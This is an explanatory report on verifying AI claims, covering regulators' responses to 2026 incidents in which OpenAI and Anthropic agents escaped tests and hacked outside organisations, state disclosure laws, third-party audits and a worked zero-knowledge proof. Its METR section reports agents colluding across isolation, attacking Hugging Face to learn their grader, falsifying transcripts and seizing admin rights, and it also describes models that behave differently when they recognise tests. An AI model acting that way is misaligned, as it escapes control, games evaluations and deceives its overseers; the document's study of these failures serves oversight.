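In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model hacked three other organisations. It is unclear whether SB 53 required either company to report this. The incidents caused no known deaths or injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so the only reporting category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That category covers only deception that occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The federal and European authorities that took up the incidents have relied on other laws.

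The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI disclosure law to enforce, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, was the first to report that the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's anonymous source, whose account is relayed in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. With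 these it can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, a comparison that readers of a system card cannot make.

OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

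Both companies had already given documents voluntarily to the AI Office in Brussels. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

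OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission, but it is not yet clear what will follow. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies".

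The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that the exemption applies to both cases because the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a laboratory test that reached the real world by accident counts as such testing.

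These inquiries show that regulators will use compulsory powers when voluntary answers do not satisfy them. They are weaker evidence that regulators could discover an incident a company had hidden, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced their breaches before regulators sent their demands. The same is true of California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*).

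### "Trust but verify" and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the most detailed defence of SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Mandatory disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design and explain their own precautions, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. On this view, it is not a serious flaw that SB 53 contains few rules about what a safe model must be like, because legislators will need the evidence to write them.

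Disclosure laws appeal to people with different politics. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours free markets, and its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

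It is sensible to gather evidence before writing detailed rules, but "verify" overstates what SB 53 provides. A state office reads summaries it cannot test, so legislators may learn mainly what companies are willing to write down. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and not stop at SB 53. After finishing their work on the report, two of its writers took jobs with interested parties, Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic.

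Some critics think the laws burden companies. Pozza, Scott and White object that the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act differs from California's 15 days. They also see another state standard as in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law. But another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) as substantially harmonized and in effect a national standard.

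The second description fits the statutes better. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline will normally also meet California's, and all three states allow companies to follow equivalent federal rules on incident reports once these exist. The main duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million, and the California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it. Companies seldom support a law they expect to burden them much, though OpenAI and Anthropic may also have hoped that the bill would head off a stricter one.

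Other critics doubt that disclosure protects anybody. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and finds only partial or vague alignment. These grades prove little, because any short statute would score badly against a broad list of principles that its drafters were not following. The paper also raises the question of whether a law built on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. That is a good question, because a company could publish an accurate account of an inadequate safety plan, follow the plan and still comply with SB 53.

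### How disclosure laws answer the five questions

The laws make it clearer *what is claimed* by requiring companies to address the same topics, but each company still writes the framework against which the state will judge it. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but sets no minimum. A company that acts when a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen would comply, and so would one that acts only when the model can design a new pathogen unaided. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

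In all three states a company may also redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, but no official approves the redactions in advance. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years, though SB 53 does not specify who may ask to see it. None of the three states requires the company to publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text with the redacted version. Such a commitment would at least let a court check years later that the company had not rewritten the original.

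The threat of penalties should help most in ensuring that a claim *was measured as stated*, since inventing a safety result is now risky for a large developer. The state cannot rerun the test, but the people who ran it know what happened. SB 53 therefore forbids companies from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. If such an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These employees may be a better safeguard against false statements about secret tests than the office that receives the companies' reports.

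The American laws barely address *whether the measured model is the one in use*. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own framework. The report need not include a fingerprint of the tested weights, so it does not help customers detect model substitution.

The required assessments cover biological weapons and runaway agents, but the state frontier laws do nothing for the applicant whom the bank refused. Training the bank's decision trees takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and buying access to another company's large model would not make the bank a frontier developer. Other rules protect the applicant. American lenders must tell people the main reasons for refusing them credit, and the AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use with separate duties.

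The threshold also exempts some developers of capable models. As training methods improve, companies can build a model of a given ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold will exclude models as capable as ones it once covered. The California legislature recognized that smaller companies' models may become dangerous, and by January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. At present they often can't, because many developers keep secret how much computation they use for training.

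It is clearer who can act on a false claim under these laws than with a voluntary model card. In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties on false statements and missing reports. New York's act expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and neither does the Illinois General Assembly's bill. But an attorney general who sees only summaries may never learn that one of them is false. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The legislature dropped that requirement before it passed the bill.

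## Third-party audits

The California officials who receive a company's safety summaries under SB 53 cannot rerun the tests behind them, but outside auditors sometimes can. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the most advanced developers check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Audits this thorough do not exist yet. Existing audits vary so much that a reader can learn little from the word "audited" without knowing what the auditor saw, who chose the questions and who could withhold the answers.

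### The steps of an audit

Suppose the bank hires an auditor to check its claims that its loan model is 95% accurate and that approval rates for two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points. The bank and the auditor first agree on the *scope*: which model, which loans and which period. A narrow scope can produce a report that is true but misleading. If the bank uses one model in its branches and a harsher one on its website, it can offer only the branch model for audit. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness".

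Auditors then need *criteria* for confirming the claim. With approval rates near 60%, an auditor who wants a margin of error of one percentage point on the difference between two groups needs about 18,400 applications from each, because 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 18,400) ≈ 0.01. She should write down the measure and the pass mark before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. For frontier models, the industry has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use this way.

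Next she needs *access* to the model and the bank's records, along with enough time and computing power. For the *testing*, she runs the model on her own data, called the *audit set*. The bank must not see this data in advance, because it could tune the model to those cases. Auditors can plant distinctive "canary" records in an audit set to help detect later whether somebody trained a model on it. She also repeats some of the bank's own tests to check whether the bank ran them as described.

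The bank can correct factual errors in her draft findings, and she records its objections and her replies. If it has refused her something without a good reason, she should count that against it, as financial auditors do. Her final report states the audit's scope, anything she had to leave out and why, her conclusions, and how confident she is in them. The bank's board, and sometimes a regulator, sees the whole report, while the public often gets a shortened version.

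Follow-up matters more for AI than for most products because providers change their systems so often. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and want the finding to lapse when any of them changes. They suggest examining things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, reviewing each new release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring everyday behaviour automatically. They found that, as of December 2025, most assessments were one-offs done under confidential contracts, and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer.

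### Queries, weights, documents and people

An auditor with query access, also called black-box access, can send inputs to a model and see the outputs. She can therefore check both of the bank's figures by running her 36,800 applications through the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit. It yields evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes less of the provider's property than stronger forms of access.

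However, queries can cover only a tiny part of what people might send to a model. If an employee rigged the bank's model to approve anyone who asks for exactly $13,370, a random sample of applications would almost certainly miss the rule, but an auditor with the decision trees could search them for it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that query-based methods are unreliable for finding such backdoors and other rare failures. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

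The weights of a large neural network are useful to auditors, even though they are harder to interpret than the rules of a decision tree. With the weights, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, search for failures systematically, and inspect the model's internal signals. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals normally hide.

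Weights do not reveal that the bank ran twenty tests and reported the best, or that it trained its model on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers. For that, the auditor needs internal documents, data and code, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. She also needs to talk to staff, who may not follow the written procedures. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them is no better off than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said in an interview with Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

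| Access | What the bank's auditor can establish | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Accuracy and approval rates on her audit set | Rules that only rare applications trigger |
| Weights | Hidden rules; which inputs make the model fail | Where the rules came from; tests the bank did not report |
| Documents and interviews | How the bank trained and tested the model, and how staff use it | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

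Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It holds for simple statistics such as a bank's approval rates, which the source code would not help to measure, but not for backdoors and dormant abilities, which matter most in models that could do serious harm.

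Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their weights. To reduce this risk, they can let auditors run any analysis on the weights through an interface that does not allow copying, have them work on company premises, or run the audit inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels and give cost estimates, which they describe as loose and very uncertain.

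| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information; a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
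| 3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; attested hardware; surprise inspections by independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest level reached in current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was then very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but that both might become possible during 2027 with enough investment.

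At the lower levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but will seldom catch a company that tries to deceive them. A sample level-1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A more skilled attacker, or the same auditors with another month, might find some. Cost is a weak reason to stop at these levels. The main duties of the state frontier laws apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

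Auditors themselves need verifiable computation at the upper levels, where they allow for the possibility that the company is lying and so need evidence it cannot fabricate. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues therefore call for cryptographic records of how the company used its chips, and at level 4, for hardware attestation.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year. They must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the software.

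The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If white men have the highest rate, at 50%, and Asian women have a rate of 35%, the *impact ratio* for Asian women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. But the city sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure.

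In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Each student spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

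These numbers do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law requires an audit only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered an email from the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

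Of 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have an incentive to withhold bad results because the city's fines reach $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a bad ratio could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. The published audits are therefore probably skewed toward good results, which makes them poor evidence about hiring software in general.

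Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a press release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

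The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper, which advises employers, also expects stricter enforcement, as the title of its *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) shows.

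### METR's six days at OpenAI

Third-party audits can be much more open-ended than the calculation Local Law 144 requires from every employer. In the summer of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It is 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

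METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's computers themselves, and they could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

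They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted to fool the program that would grade them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They also wrongly believed that the program would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

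The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. For the first visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the board for other purposes. METR pointed out this limitation in its drafts, and OpenAI eventually searched simply for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

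The agreement excluded several questions that the public might care about more. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned fixes would work. It also did not investigate the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which weakened one of its findings. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but could not rule it out.

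The team had far too much text to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that these agents had lied. The broad findings on who communicated and what they did rest on a lot of evidence and are probably right. The findings on motives call for more caution because they depend on anecdotes that the analysis agents selected.

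### Laws that would require audits

OpenAI could have refused to give METR access. In 2026, three states passed laws meant to make audits compulsory or improve their quality. Bruce Barcott describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of the bills. Only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, starting in 2028. It also sets rules on what auditors may see and on keeping and publishing the results.

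California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration could keep out incompetent firms, but if the state defines an audit broadly, it could also bar academics and journalists who test AI systems without an invitation. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

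The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the company supported parts of the bill, which leaves it free to oppose the provisions it finds most burdensome. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

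In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy warn that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), also published by the Center, they set conditions for a system that works. Auditors must consider the mechanisms most likely to cause serious harm, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than the companies. They say the scope of New York's hiring law was apparently too narrow to change what employers do. Illinois may have a similar problem, because its audits serve a law about catastrophic risk.

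### Who pays, and who grants access

If a company chooses and pays its auditor, she knows that she may lose next year's contract if she writes a harsh report. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and those companies. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditing firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few clients, so Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that bypass the audited company.

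METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis and depended on the company for access. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR secured the right to state whether the redactions mattered, and it reports that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text points out. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

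A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law to compel it after serious incidents. Such a law seems right for the worst cases, because a volunteer investigator can be honest and thorough, as METR appears to have been, but cannot compel a company to give access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst of them.

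Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive material but not suppress a result for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The danger is real, but Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than documents, and they can't question staff without getting to know them. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce the problem, but some expertise would be lost.

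Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. A company with valuable secrets needs rules on who may disclose them, even to an auditor it has invited. But if employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, they will say less. An audit agreement could partly address this by naming the staff who may speak to the auditor and promising them protection for what they say.

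There are also too few auditors. AI Audits USA cites an academic study which found that three firms, including DCI, produced over half of the published audits under New York's hiring law. For frontier models, Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many people with the right skills hold shares in the companies they would examine, and Brundage and colleagues accept that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would let shareholders who disclose their holdings assist with an audit but not lead it.

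### Models that recognise tests

An audit is useful only if the system behaves the same way for the auditor as for everyone else. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with employees of AI laboratories. The written reasoning of older models sometimes included explicit recognition of the user. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this no longer happens with newer models, which makes the effect harder to spot.

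Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that samples of everyday use do not reveal new problems before they occur. Auditors probably need both everyday samples and artificial tests, because everyday use seldom includes rare disasters, and a model may recognise an artificial test of one. Access to weights may help, because an auditor can look in the model's internal signals for signs that it recognised a test, even when its written reasoning contains none.

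The bank could route an auditor's queries to a more lenient model if they arrive from a known account, even though its decision trees cannot identify her. She can guard against this by mixing her test cases with ordinary applications or by requiring evidence of which model produced each answer.

### What an auditor can settle

Audits are most useful for checking whether a claim *was measured as stated*. An auditor with access to the model can repeat the measurement on fresh data, and one with access to the internal records can find the nineteen tests the bank left out. She also has to establish *what is claimed*, because she cannot test the bank's accuracy figure until the bank specifies a period and a group of borrowers.

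The auditor is much less able to settle *whether the measured model is the one in use*. She can compare the two during the audit, but her finding applies only to the version she examined, on that date. Brundage and colleagues warn that it may become misleading within days or weeks. If she examines the bank's model in January and the bank replaces it in June, applicants will not learn of the change from her report.

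If a claim is false, an auditor can refuse to endorse it but cannot fine anyone. Under New York's hiring law, applicants have no right to sue, and the city's department can impose penalties but has rarely looked for violations. Someone must also be able to act against a bad auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

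In judging whether *the measure answers the concern*, auditors can notice problems that nobody told them to look for, which no document, statute or proof can do. A model that approves everybody could satisfy both of the bank's claims, and a cryptographic proof of the two figures would be valid. An auditor who glanced at the decisions would see that the model refuses no one and would question its purpose. METR's agreement with OpenAI contained no question about how the company's staff had selected the first 285 transcripts, but the investigators raised it anyway and ended up with more than four times as many transcripts.

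## How a zero-knowledge proof shows which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof attached to an answer can show a customer which model wrote it, which an auditor who tested a model months earlier cannot do. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, introduced FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta language model with 400 billion weights. The real proofs cover billions of numbers, but most of the steps can be worked through by hand using a model with four weights.

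### The statement and its hidden part

Suppose the company that sells answers has published a commitment to its weights. A customer sends an input x and receives an output y. The company has to prove this statement:

*"I know weights W that match the published commitment, and the model with weights W turns input x into output y."*

The commitment, the input x, the output y and the list of operations the model performs are public. The weights, the random string inside the commitment and every number the model computes in getting from x to y are hidden. Cryptographers call the hidden part the *witness*.

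*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a proof system into three programs. KeyGen prepares public parameters for a given computation. Prove takes the public part and the witness and produces a proof. Verify takes the public part and the proof, but not the witness, and returns "accept" or "reject".

The system is *complete* if Verify accepts every honest proof. It is *sound* if Verify almost never accepts a false statement, even from a company that replaces Prove with its own program. It has *knowledge soundness* if anyone who could rerun a successful prover with different random challenges could extract the weights from it, which guarantees that the company holds the weights.

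The system is *zero-knowledge* if someone who has only the public part could generate transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. Because she could do this without the weights, she can learn nothing about the weights from real transcripts. She can generate them because she may choose the random challenges in advance. A real prover may not, so this is consistent with soundness, which requires that someone without the weights should not be able to produce a convincing proof.

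The proof shows only where an answer came from, so an answer with a valid proof can still be wrong. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, covers separate research on models that prove to a checker that an answer is correct.

### Committing to the weights

Suppose the model is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so if all four inputs are 1, the output is 11.

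In FlashProve and similar systems, the company commits to these weights with a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each entry in a list, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The root is the commitment. To reveal one entry, the company sends it with one hash for each level of the tree. For a list of a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The company could also commit to the weights by hashing them all together with a random string, but then it could open the commitment only by revealing all of them.

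The list contains an encoded form of the weights. In a Reed–Solomon code, the weights define a polynomial, and the list holds the polynomial's values at more points than there are weights. Two different polynomials of degree below k can agree at no more than k − 1 points. If the company evaluates a polynomial with k coefficients at 2k points, the lists for two different sets of weights therefore differ in more than half of their entries, even if only one weight differs. A checker who looks at a few random entries is very likely to notice a substitution.

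When the weights are public, customers can also check that the commitment is to the right model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for open-weight models that uses a plain Merkle root, which anyone can recompute from the published weights. Customers of a model with secret weights still depend on an auditor's signature.

### Rewriting the model as arithmetic over a finite field

Language models normally compute with rounded decimals, and the last digits can depend on the chip and the order in which it adds numbers. A proof needs one exact answer, so current systems usually apply the proof to an integer version, a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The company then writes each step as an equation over a *finite field*, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. The four-weight example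 uses p = 101.

Finite fields keep numbers small. In a finite field, a non-zero polynomial of degree d is still zero at no more than d points, and the rest of the proof depends on this fact. Two different straight lines therefore cross at most once, even modulo 101.

Reduction also gives a company a way to cheat. Modulo 101, 11 and 112 are the same, so the company could report the neuron's output as 112 and still satisfy the equation. Sable's prime, about 2.1 billion, is only a few times larger than some values in the calculation. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 537 million, and a term in the attention calculation can reach twice that. Solberg therefore sets limits on every quantity so that any equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for ordinary whole numbers. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, which leaves much more room.

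The company must also prove that it rounded correctly. To divide z by 256 and round down, it supplies a quotient q and a remainder s and proves that z = 256q + s, with s between 0 and 255. For z = 1,000, q must be 3 and s must be 232. Without the limit on s, the company could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 488, because 256 × 2 + 488 also equals 1,000.

### A sumcheck by hand

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. *Sumcheck* is a protocol for proving that a long sum has a stated value without making the checker add it up.

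The company labels its four weights (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and finds a polynomial that equals 0, 2, 3 and 6 at those points:

f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy.

All four inputs to the neuron are 1, so its output is the sum of these four values. The company claims that the sum is 11. It then exchanges two rounds of messages with the checker.

1. The company adds up the values over y and leaves x as a variable. It sends f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 5X + 3. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11. She picks a random challenge, 4. Since 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, the company now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
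2. The company sends f(4, Y) = 7Y + 8. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 15, and confirms that they add up to 23. She picks another challenge, 5, for which the message gives 7 × 5 + 8 = 43.

The one remaining claim is that f(4, 5) = 43. The checker tests it against the commitment, using a method described below. The claim is true, because 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 43, so she accepts.

Suppose the company has served a cheaper model whose last weight is 7, and claims that its output, 12, came from the committed model. The company can follow the protocol with the cheaper model's polynomial, 2x + 3y + 2xy. Its first message is 6X + 3, which passes the first test because 3 + 9 = 12. With the challenge 4, the claim becomes 27. Its second message is 11Y + 8, which also passes because 8 + 19 = 27. With the challenge 5, the claim becomes 63. But the committed polynomial has the value 43 at (4,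 5), so the company can't open the commitment to 63, and the checker rejects the proof.

The two polynomials differ by xy, so this company would have escaped detection only if the checker had picked 0 in one of the rounds. Other false messages would hardly improve its chances. Any first message that passes the check for 12 must be a different line from 5X + 3, and two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges turns the false claim into a true one. Otherwise the company enters the second round with another false claim and again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping. Its total chance of escaping is at most 2/101, or about 2%.

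For a sumcheck with v rounds, in which each message has degree at most d, over a field with |F| elements, the bound is

probability of accepting a false sum ≤ v × d / |F|.

### From one neuron to a whole model

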